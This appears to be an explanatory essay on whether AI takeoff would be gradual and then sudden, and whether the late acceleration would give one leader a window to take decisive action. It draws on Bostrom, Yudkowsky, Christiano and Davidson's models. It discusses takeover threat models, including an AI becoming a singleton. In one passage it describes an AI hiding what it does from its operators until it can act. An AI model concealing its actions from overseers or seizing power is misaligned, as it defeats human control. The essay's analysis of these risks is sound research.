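# Gradual, then sudden AI takeoff: whether a late acceleration gives one leader a window for decisive action

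## The question and the argument behind it

AI takeoff is the passage from AI that assists people to AI far more capable than people across most fields. If AI systems help chemists with parts of their work this year, and some weeks or years later a successor runs whole research programmes better than any chemist and is just as capable in engineering and military planning, the takeoff is the time between the two. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on a forum that hosted much of the debate, puts the start at roughly human-level AI and the end at AI that can control the fate of civilisation. A soft or slow takeoff lasts years or decades, while a hard or fast one might last weeks or hours.

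Some forecasters expect AI takeoff to be gradual at first and then sudden. In their view, AI improves steadily and spreads through the economy for as long as human researchers limit the pace of AI research (the gradual phase). Once AI systems do most or all of that research, progress speeds up sharply (the late acceleration). This can happen without a discontinuous jump. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with Mount Everest, whose face is steep even though each spot on it is only slightly higher than the spot a millimetre away.

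When AI progress is gradual, the leading company or state is usually only slightly ahead, and others can watch it, copy it or join forces against it. A sharp acceleration at the end might upset this balance of power. People who agree about whether the acceleration will happen often disagree about whether it would give one actor a short period in which to settle the outcome alone.

### What a leader might gain, and what it might do

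In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard term for the largest possible lead, a "decisive strategic advantage". *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group, gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". A state would have such an advantage if its AI could disarm every other state and keep them disarmed.

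The bar for a decisive strategic advantage is high. Readers of the summary argued over whether the United States had one in 1945. One thought that a few atomic bombs on Soviet cities, with more to follow quickly, could have brought the world under American control. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing a great deal of territory and most of its manufacturing, and would sooner have overrun the rest of Europe than given in. We can't settle the disagreement from history, but it shows that being the only country with the most powerful weapon may not be enough. What counts as enough also changes over time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology able to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not dominate today's, and that domination may require much more than the power to destroy.

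Bostrom distinguished between having the advantage and using it. An actor with the advantage could use it to become a singleton, his term for a single global decision-maker strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. He thought a superintelligent AI was more likely to take that step than a human group in the same position.

A leader might want something narrower, a decisive action, which is a step by one actor that ends the period in which others could build catastrophic AI. The usual example is a developer that uses its own safe and very capable AI to shut down every other advanced AI project in the world, by force though perhaps without violence. Most of the literature calls this a pivotal act, but LessWrong defines that phrase more broadly, to include any good event that settles a win or drastically raises the chance of one. Its entry on the term compares AI research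 to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a ruinous one. Changing the aces in the deck from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, while raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be good but not pivotal. By that standard, using an AI to copy fifty human researchers into software and run them 10,000 times faster than life would be pivotal, because they could then work on AI safety for what to them would be centuries. It would not be a decisive action in the narrow sense, because others could still build catastrophic AI.

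Many actors could also reach the same end together through a pivotal process, which consists of agreements, laws and gradual measures. For example, several states could license large data centres, chipmakers could build monitoring into their chips, and companies could harden their networks, until after some years nobody could build a catastrophic system unnoticed. Andrew Critch prefers this route and argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that merely planning a pivotal act harms the institution that plans it.

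### How the dispute arose

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* traces the idea of a feedback loop in AI to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, he argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities would design even better machines. He called the result an intelligence explosion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the loop a simple mathematical form in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). A fixed investment in a bond pays out at a constant rate, so the total y grows in a straight line, y = mt, where t is time and m the rate of return. If the returns are reinvested, the total grows in proportion to its size, dy/dt = my, which gives the compound-interest curve y = e^(mt). Human researchers improving AI resemble the first case, and an AI improving itself resembles the second, though its growth may be steeper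 than compound interest. Yudkowsky expected such a loop either to peter out quickly or to "go FOOM", and thought diminishing returns were unlikely to be just strong enough to keep it at a pace people could follow. One reader objected that m can take any value, and that without an estimate of it the equation does not show whether takeoff would be fast or slow. Much of the later work on takeoff is an attempt to estimate m.

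Bostrom then considered how an intelligence explosion would affect a race between projects. He estimated that leading projects in past technologies were a few months to a few years ahead of their nearest competitors. If a takeoff took less time than that, the first project would finish before the second began its own. Even if the second began only slightly after the first, accelerating progress could leave it far less capable when the first reached superintelligence.

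That case depends on two quantities that are easily confused. A clock-time lead is how long the closest rival needs to reach the leader's current capability. A capability gap is the difference between them at one moment. A three-month lead is a gap of about 19% if AI capability doubles every year, but a thousandfold gap if it grows tenfold every month.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, doubted this whole account. In a guest section of KatjaGrace's summary, he observed that new technologies normally spread through the world, or at least through a country or wartime coalition, and seldom leave a small group in command. The small group does less research than everyone else combined, so the rest overtake it. It also has a strong incentive to sell or lease the technology, which is worth more the more widely people use it. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise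 in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which Christiano thought conceivable but unlikely. He still agreed with Bostrom, in the discussion below the summary, that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise.

The economist Robin Hanson had been Yudkowsky's main opponent in 2008. By 2018, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts, Christiano had taken over the gradualist side. His post *Takeoff Speeds* revived some of Hanson's arguments and added others. He argued that a worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, and that a somewhat worse version of very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. Weaker AI would therefore transform the world first, and he proposed to measure this change by the growth of the world economy. When an AI that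 could have conquered the world of 2018 arrived, other AIs would be nearly as powerful, and no single project would stand out.

The hybrid view accepts most of this but adds the explosion at the end. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on a small research wiki, describes a soft takeoff that lasts until AI is somewhat below human level in general intelligence, then a hard takeoff once it crosses some threshold. On this reading, the two camps had been answering different questions, since Christiano was describing the shape of progress before takeoff and Yudkowsky the speed of takeoff once it was under way. The notes leave open whether the two men disagreed about the speed at all. They also quote the researcher Eric Drexler, who considers it extremely implausible that high-level AI could arrive without earlier AI that a clever and well-resourced group could have used to decisive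 effect. If a fast takeoff comes, he expects a slow one to be well advanced by then.

If the hybrid is right, some of the practical conclusions that Christiano drew from slow takeoff still hold, according to Issawiki. AI's importance would be obvious well before any catastrophe, and policy-makers would have time to respond. Other conclusions look shakier. Safety methods tested on weaker systems might not carry over to the final ones. The final systems might also be so much better than their predecessors that whoever built them first would have a massive advantage, which Christiano's gradual phase had seemed to rule out. The notes suggest he might reply that the runners-up would have AI nearly as capable, could fight back fairly well, and would soon reach the leader's earlier position, even if the leader had moved on by then.

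That guess comes close to the main point of disagreement, but it leaves open what "fairly well" and "soon" mean. Kokotajlo (2019) tried to answer this from historical cases in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, and later wrote that his argument contained a big mistake.

### The window

The leader is the company, state or joint project that controls the most capable AI at a given time. Control matters because, as KatjaGrace notes, all the copies of an AI program could together outperform humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage if different parties controlled different copies.

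The window opens when the leader becomes able to carry out a decisive action, and closes when a rival or coalition of rivals becomes able to block or match it. To use the window, the leader must recognise its position, decide what to do and complete the action before the window closes. In a hypothetical case where the window lasts 92 days and the action takes 61, the leader has 31 days to recognise its position and agree on a plan. If that takes 35 days, the action finishes four days too late.

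A large lead doesn't guarantee a window. If rivals can block the action (t₂) before the leader can attempt it (t₁), there is no window. Blocking may also require much less capability than catching up. A government that can send police into a data centre, or a state with nuclear weapons, could stop a leader whose AI it can't match, which would make the window shorter than the clock-time lead. The window can also be longer than the lead, because the leader keeps improving. A rival that reaches the leader's March level in June has to stop the leader as it is in June, which may be much harder.

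The window could also open before the leader has a full decisive strategic advantage. An actor that could dominate the world completely could presumably shut down competing AI projects, but a leader might be able to do so with a smaller advantage. If Drexler is right about the earlier systems, a window could even open during the gradual phase.

### The argument in six premises

The case that the late acceleration reopens a window which the gradual phase had seemed to close runs as follows.

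1. Progress stays gradual until AI systems do most or all AI research. Until then rivals stay fairly close together, and AI spreads through economies, governments and armies.

2. Progress then accelerates. In the purest form, a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software very fast and ever faster on a fixed stock of chips, so nobody has to wait for new factories.

3. The leader's capability gap widens. The leader enters the acceleration first, and the same clock-time lead comes to stand for a much larger difference in what its AI can do.

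4. The gap survives leaks and rivals. Theft, copying, purchase and alliances among the followers do not close it before the leader can use it.

5. The gap is large enough to be decisive in a world already equipped with AI. The leader has to beat defenders who have had years of capable AI of their own, which is a harder task than surprising the world of 2014 or 2018.

6. The leader can recognise the moment and act in time. It has to know that the window is open, have an action ready, and complete it before the close.

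The argument requires all six premises to be true. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all six together a chance of about 26%. At 95% each, the figure is about 74%. The probabilities have to be conditional because the premises are not independent. A sharper acceleration under the second premise would make the third and fifth more likely to hold, but it might make the sixth less likely, since the leader would have less time to notice. None of the six premises concerns whether such a window would be good.

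A false premise would not rule out a window. The first premise could fail, for example, because a sudden jump comes early, before AI has spread very far. The leader's rivals would then have much weaker AI to defend themselves with. This scenario is close to the one Bostrom and Yudkowsky started from.

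## How progress can be gradual first and sudden later

The first premise, that AI progress stays gradual until AI systems do most or all AI research, could fail in two ways. AI could improve suddenly while people still do most of the research. Or partly automated research could speed up progress so much that there is no sharp acceleration when AI takes over. It is hard to judge how likely either is because writers on takeoff use "slow", "gradual" and "fast" for several different things.

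### What "slow" and "fast" describe

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last, not by how smooth they are. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, he called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. An AI whose ability doubled every week would improve continuously, passing through every level on its way up, yet it would be a thousand times more capable after ten weeks.

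Many people say "slow takeoff" when they mean a continuous one. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that a continuous takeoff might well take less time than a discontinuous one. Astral Codex Ten adds that the "slow" world has better AI at every date before the sudden jump in the "fast" world, because its early systems have already helped with research. When Christiano framed it this way, Yudkowsky objected that the two sides don't share a fixed date at which superintelligence comes within reach (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). On his graph, the slow curve starts to climb shortly before the fast one peaks, and reaches the top later.

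The late acceleration is a jump in the speed of progress, which differs from a jump in the level of capability. If AI had been doubling in capability every year and began to double every fortnight, a hundredfold gain would take about three months, and every intermediate system would still exist, though only for a few days. If an AI a hundred times more capable than any before it appeared overnight, no intermediate system would ever have existed, and rivals would have had nothing to copy or prepare against.

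In *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) divide takeoff speed into how long the handover from human to AI researchers takes, how much faster research runs afterwards, and whether it then keeps accelerating. They think the handover could take from months to decades, and could leave AI progress two or a hundred times as fast. A ten-year handover could therefore still end in extremely fast research. A hybrid takeoff might be slow for a decade or more and then fast for only some months.

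### Three ways to measure a takeoff

Christiano measures takeoff speed by the growth of the world economy. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year. He expected a slow takeoff but, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

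Tom Davidson used a different measure in his 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He measured the time from when AI could readily automate a fifth of all cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from reorganising their work around the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run all the copies. Davidson chose this measure over economic growth because AI capabilities might explode while bottlenecks delayed any effect on output.

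Davidson estimated that training AI able to do all the tasks would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do a fifth of them, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. In his best-guess scenario, crossing that gap took about 12 years with human investment alone, but only about five when partial automation by AI sped up research and the wider economy along the way.

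In 2023, he made his own guesses of a 10% chance that takeoff would take less than about four months, a 50% chance that it would take three years or less, and a 10% chance that it would take more than 20 years. For AI research tasks alone, his median was five years. That period starts earlier, because AI may already be able to do most AI research tasks by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the general economy. He expected superintelligence less than a year after AI could do everything, a point his forecast placed around 2043.

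Davidson's later measure, with Hadshar and MacAskill, covers only the research itself. They compare how much progress would speed up with 1% more human researchers and with 1% more AI researchers. The transition begins when the AI speed-up first exceeds a tenth of the human speed-up and ends when it exceeds nine tenths. Davidson and colleagues call these cut-offs arbitrary. Taken literally, the second would start the era in which AI does almost all the work when AI accounts for only about 47% of the combined speed-up, so they may have meant nine tenths of the total.

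The same events can count as a slow takeoff on one measure and a fast one on another. Suppose AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2038. Licensing rules, lawsuits and old equipment hold back adoption, so world output grows by 4% a year until 2034, then by 6%, 8%, 10% and 15% in the next four years, or about 45% in total. In 2039, factories run by AI come into service and output doubles. On Davidson's 2023 measure, this takeoff lasted eight years, well over twice his median. On Christiano's, it was fast, because output did not double over any four-year period before it doubled in a single year.

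### The dispute over GDP

World output can behave like this even if everyone adopts AI at once. Christiano worked through an example in a reply to the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. Suppose AI can replace people perfectly, so that world output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Over the previous four years, the total rose from just over 1 to 2 times human output, and ordinary growth would make that more than a doubling. Tripling every year is therefore roughly the boundary between a slow and a fast takeoff.

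If AI output grew fivefold every year, just as smoothly, the world economy would begin its one-year doubling when AI output was only a third of human output. AI would have added only about a third to the economy over the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast despite the smooth growth.

Christiano thought that AI output was more than tripling each year, and he raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Most of that probability was for takeoffs close to the boundary between slow and fast, and he gave less than 10% to an abrupt leap. He expected several things to slow the process down, mainly that people and AI produce more together than they would separately. He also conceded that the conclusion might depend on how one values AI research relative to other intellectual work.

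Yudkowsky had a more fundamental objection. He expected the economy to grow at about 5% a year until a superintelligence killed everyone within seconds, with no period of spectacular growth first. In his view, regulation and slow institutions keep output on trend, so an AI that could design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would change very little, because design is no longer what delays vaccines.

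Yudkowsky also argued that a slightly less capable AI could have much smaller effects. Chimpanzees, he said, have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but nowhere near 10% of the impact. Similarly, an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have a reason to wait, while one that could hide everything might act. Christiano had already answered the chimpanzee comparison. He argued that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science or build an economy, whereas AI developers are trying to make useful systems, so usefulness should rise more evenly. Yudkowsky replied that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change to an ape brain had opened up many fields at once.

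The comparison does suggest that some kinds of mind could have such a threshold, but it doesn't show whether AI has one, or whether AI would cross it before or after research is automated. If AI crossed it while people still did most of the research, the first premise would be false. Crossing it later would fit the hybrid view well.

Kokotajlo objects to GDP for a different reason. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he thinks this could come years before growth picks up. The skills needed for politics or war might be easier to develop than those needed to run an economy. A takeover might take less time than building new factories, and rival states might hoard their best AI instead of selling it. He pointed out that by 1700 European powers already ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output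 still seemed to be on its old trend.

One critic replied that growth was already unusual by then. The United Kingdom's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, but by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent supported him less than he had thought. His general point doesn't depend on that precedent, and it also applies in the other direction. If the first human-level AI cost $10,000 an hour to run, it might be able to outmanoeuvre its opponents long before it was cheap enough to transform the economy. Output could then double over four years before it first doubled in one year, and the takeoff would count as slow even though the outcome had been settled near the start.

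Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, prefers to measure progress in physical technology. She imagines that AI automates all intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics in 2028, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace would then happen in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI spends some months improving itself while physical technology hardly changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months or even days. On the slow view, AI must also automate the factories that supply it, so physical progress picks up earlier and more evenly, though the world is still unrecognisable within years. Cotra notes that AI capabilities might rise smoothly throughout, while people outside the AI companies experienced a sudden change.

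GDP is a better guide to how far AI has spread than to how capable the leader's AI is. The first premise includes both spread and capability. If Yudkowsky or Kokotajlo is right, capability could rise gradually for years without AI spreading much.

### How partial automation hides the speed-up

If a research project takes 100 days of human work and AI makes half of that work instant, the project takes 50 days and the pace doubles. In general, if AI makes a share s of the work instant and people do the rest no faster than before, the pace rises by a factor of 1/(1−s), which is 2 at 50%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%.

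If AI took over another ten percentage points of research work every year, research would run twice as fast after five years, five times as fast after eight and ten times as fast after nine. Most of the speed-up would come at the end, even though the rate of automation stayed constant. An outsider could easily mistake a company that had automated half its research for one that had hired a lot of people.

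A modest effect today is therefore weak evidence against a large one later. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI's contribution to AI research is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. We would expect this shortly before a sharp acceleration, but also if the tasks that still need humans were going to hold progress back for decades.

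Among other simplifications, the formula assumes that no research task can substitute for another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead lets researchers make up for a shortage of one kind of work by doing more of another, with a number σ between 0 and 1 measuring how well this works. If there are L people and AI can do a share α of the tasks, research capacity can't exceed L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)), however much AI labour there is. This reduces to the simple formula when σ is 0, but the ceiling is far higher at the paper's value of 0.61.

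AI labour is also limited, because every copy needs chips to run on. The last column below applies Tadepalli's equations to a company with ten times as much AI labour as human labour. All figures are multiples of what the human researchers could do alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | No substitution, unlimited AI labour | σ = 0.61, unlimited AI labour | σ = 0.61, AI labour ten times human labour |
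|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | about 6 | about 4 |
| 90% | 10 | about 370 | about 11 |
| 99% | 100 | about 130,000 | 11 |

The late acceleration almost disappears in the last column. A third of the gain has arrived by the time AI can do half the tasks, and going from 90% to 99% adds practically nothing, because the company has run out of AI workers to put on the new tasks. Progress accelerates sharply at the end only if AI labour becomes very plentiful at about the time AI learns the last tasks. The second premise covers whether better software could supply that labour on a fixed stock of chips.

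Adding research capacity does not speed up progress proportionally. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and after each improvement, the remaining ones are harder to find. Some steps also take time no matter who does them. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months, while new chip technology takes many months to reach factories and a new chip plant takes years to build. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time from one AI to the successor it helps build the generation time. If that time stays fixed, progress can be very fast but cannot grow without limit in a finite time, however large each improvement is.

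Davidson and colleagues think software is still the most likely place for a sudden acceleration. The tasks in software research are less varied than those in chip-making, people can do all of them on a computer, and there is plenty of data to train on. In early 2025, they estimated that leading companies each had only a few hundred people working on software research, and thought AI could raise this to the equivalent of millions. The estimates they collected for the resulting speed-up in software progress ranged from 2 to 20 times, though they called these estimates very speculative.

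A few tasks that are hard to automate might still require people for a long time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds indirect evidence that such tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. But nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate, or on how much they would slow everything else.

### Whether earlier AI smooths the turn

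The main objection to a sudden late acceleration is that AI will have been speeding up research for years before it fully automates it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, raises this objection to its own model. If full automation makes software progress 30 times as fast as it is today, the systems just before it might already have made progress 10 times as fast, so the final step would only triple the pace. The earlier systems would also have found the easiest improvements, leaving less for their successors to gain.

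One reply is that a smoother acceleration may still be quick. If AI goes from doing half of AI research to doing all of it within a year, it matters little to a rival whether the pace rose in one step or twenty. In Davidson's 2023 model, help from earlier AI shortened the whole takeoff. The objection is stronger if the handover takes a decade, since rivals would then have years to see the speed-up and respond.

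Davidson and Houlden tested the objection with a variant of their model, the "gradual boost". Their main simulation begins on the day AI takes over all of a company's AI research. It applies the full speed-up at once, by a factor between 2 and 32 with a median of 8. In the variant, AI starts by adding 10% to the pace of software progress, and the boost grows linearly over five years to the same maximum. The chance of at least three years' worth of AI progress within a single year rises only slightly, from 56% to 59%, while the chance of at least ten years' worth rises from 17% to 32%.

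The explosion is larger in Davidson and Houlden's simulation with a gradual start, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of that start because they also changed other inputs. They raised the median returns to research from 1.2 to 1.7, and the median room for improvement from 11 to 14 years' worth of progress at recent rates. They did this because the main simulation starts later and its lower figures already allow for what earlier AI would have used up. Forethought attributes the more dramatic results to these inputs.

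The straight line is also an assumption, and it makes much of the speed-up happen earlier. With the median boost, AI makes software progress about two and a half times as fast after one year. In the example where AI takes over ten percentage points of the work each year, the same speed-up takes six years. The simulation also counts the fastest year no matter when it occurs. The simulation gives some reason to think that years of visible acceleration could still lead to a very fast year, but not that the fast year would begin abruptly or surprise rivals.

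## Whether automated AI research would keep speeding up

When AI takes over a company's AI research, progress jumps to a faster pace because the company suddenly has far more researchers. Progress might then keep speeding up, since better software lets the same chips run more and better AI researchers. It might also slow down again, because researchers find the easy improvements first and each later one takes more work. The software intelligence explosion in the second premise happens only if the research force grows faster than the difficulty of finding new improvements.

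Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The next doubling needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the one after that needs 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months, so progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the first three take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. All later doublings would also happen within eight months of the start, by which time the software would in theory be infinitely good, though real software would reach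 some limit first.

Whether software progress speeds up depends on r, the returns to research, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Each software doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1 and more time if it is below 1. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, compare this with human population growth. More people could farm more land and also think of better ways to farm it, so the food supply more than doubled when the population did. The population took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 years to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion.

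Progress can be quick for a while even if r is below 1. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software still becomes about 30 times better in ten months.

### How the doubling times change

In Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought, the number of chips stays fixed and three equations describe the loop:

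Ṡ = a R^λ S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α (cC)^(1−α)

L = dS

S is the level of the software and Ṡ is the rate at which it improves. S doubles when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. R is the research input, which combines research labour, L, with computing power for experiments, C. The exponent α is the weight of labour relative to experiments. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the research input makes progress only about 50% faster. β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better, and the constants a, b, c and d only set the starting pace.

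The last equation closes the loop. AI does all the research, so software that is twice as good supplies twice as much labour. Putting the three equations together makes the growth rate of software proportional to S^(λα−β). Growth therefore speeds up if λα is greater than β, or in other words if r = λα/β is greater than 1. The length of each doubling follows from the one before:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r−1)), where p = λα

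If r is 1, the exponent is zero and every doubling takes equally long. If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last. How quickly the doubling times shrink also depends on p, which measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. Davidson and Houlden's median for p is 0.3, so doubling the labour makes progress about 23% faster.

They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, and their median guess is that full automation would make software progress eight times as fast. The first doubling would then take about 11.4 days. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before (a factor of 2^(−0.05)). At r = 0.8, it takes about 105% as long (a factor of 2^(0.075)).

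| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2 | 11.4 days | 11.0 days | 10.6 days | 33 days |
| r = 0.8 | 11.4 days | 12.0 days | 12.7 days | 36 days |

The software is eight times as good after three doublings, and the two cases reach that point three days apart. It would be very hard to tell from the first month which side of the threshold r was on. But if r stayed constant, 20 doublings, or a millionfold improvement, would take about five and a half months at r = 1.2 and thirteen months at r = 0.8.

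In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero when software hits its limit. If r starts at the median of 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit. On the median estimate of the limit, that is a bit less than two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of improvement. In the median case, progress therefore jumps to a much faster pace, speeds up slightly, and then slows down over a long period.

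### The forecast and the guesses behind it

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, varying the initial speed-up from 2-fold to 32-fold, the returns to research from 0.4 to 3.6, and the distance to the limit from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They gave returns above 1 about a 60% chance. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the distance to the limit equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that rate.

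The previous section gave the chances of at least three years of AI progress happening in one year (about 60%) and of at least ten (20%). The same paper also found about a 40% chance of three years' progress within four months.

It isn't obvious how much of this comes from progress feeding on itself. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to additional computing power. If the stock of chips is fixed, making three years of AI progress in one year therefore requires software to improve six times as fast as it does now. If the initial speed-up is more than sixfold, this can happen without further acceleration. The last column below shows how often the initial speed-up would be enough if the pace then stayed constant and software had no limit.

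| AI progress at recent rates | Full simulation | Initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years within one year | about 60% | about 60% |
| 3 years within four months | about 40% | about 20% |
| 10 years within one year | about 20% | about 20% |
| 10 years within four months | about 10% | 0% |

The best-known result, the 60%, is about what we'd expect from a single jump in pace, because over a whole year the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down or hit the limit roughly cancel out. Further acceleration matters much more for the four-month results. It doubles the chance of three years' progress in that time, and no run could reach ten years' progress without it.

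All the main inputs involve guesswork. For the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour. Five AI researchers estimated how much this would speed up AI progress. Their estimates of the total effect implied that software would improve about 10 times as fast, while their separate estimates for each source of speed-up implied 28 times as fast. The simulation's equations give a factor of 15. Davidson and Houlden settled on 8 to be cautious, partly because earlier AI would already have found some of the improvements.

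The estimate of r starts from a finding by Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, that training efficiency in image recognition doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden double this to 2.8 because more efficient training also makes it possible to train more capable models on the same budget. They then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting. They lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find the easy ideas that each new scale of hardware brings, and to 1.2 because returns will probably have worsened by 2030. The final estimate is only 0.2 above the threshold, which is less than the smallest of these five adjustments, 0.5.

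Estimates from other fields are also inconclusive. Eth and Davidson list Epoch's central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Even for image recognition, the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson's own range for AI software on a fixed stock of chips is 0.5 to 2. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software alone would sustain an acceleration at about 50%.

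The distance to the limit is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI that can automate the research will take about 10^28 operations, compared with roughly 10^24 for everything a person learns in a lifetime. Matching human learning would improve training efficiency by 2 to 6 orders of magnitude. They add another 4 to 10 for going beyond the brain's limits, such as how little data it gets for its size. For comparison, the largest gain in training efficiency that Epoch has documented is two orders of magnitude in three years.

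### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

Automated AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas for better training methods. Josh You of Epoch estimates that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If experiments limit the pace of research, millions of automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

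How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. A bakery whose ovens are full can't bake more bread by hiring more bakers, so its σ is close to zero. σ is higher for a removal firm that is short of vans, because it can hire more people to load them faster. The previous section applied σ to different research tasks, but here the two inputs are research labour and computing power for experiments.

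Davidson and Houlden set σ to 1 and call this an important assumption. At that value, more labour always helps, though by less and less. Below 1, there is a ceiling on what labour can achieve. Suppose labour and experiments start with equal weight, and the company then gets 900 times as much labour (L = 900) with the same chips. The standard formula for the research input, R = (½L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½)^(σ/(σ−1)), gives the following multiples of the original input.

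| σ | With 900 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 30 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 240 | no ceiling |

A σ slightly below 1 could also end the acceleration early. At 0.8, the large increase in AI labour would reduce the weight of labour in research from 0.5 to about 0.15. An r of 1.2 would then fall to about 0.4, and each doubling would take longer than the last from the start.

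Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025) doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. One order of magnitude is about two years of progress if algorithms become three times as efficient every year. Davidson and Houlden expect at least several orders of magnitude.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025) from how AI companies' use of labour and experimental compute varied with the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. A major uncertainty is whether the need for experimental compute grows as companies train larger models. If small experiments are good enough, more efficient software lets the same chips run more of them. But if informative experiments have to be nearly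 as large as the leading models, they will still need a lot of compute however good the software gets.

Eth and Davidson think companies could work around the shortage, for several reasons. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, which suggests that small experiments can be informative. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. Or they could concentrate on methods that need few chips, such as better prompts and better tools for existing models.

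Davidson and Houlden also argue that software has recently improved quickly even though companies can't run more experiments at the largest scale than before, because their largest models have grown along with their supply of chips. They cite interviews for the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI researchers guessed that having a tenth of the compute would slow their work by only 40%. These guesses suggest that research could withstand a modest shortage, but a company with 900 times the labour would have a 900th of the compute per unit of labour, and nobody has worked under those conditions.

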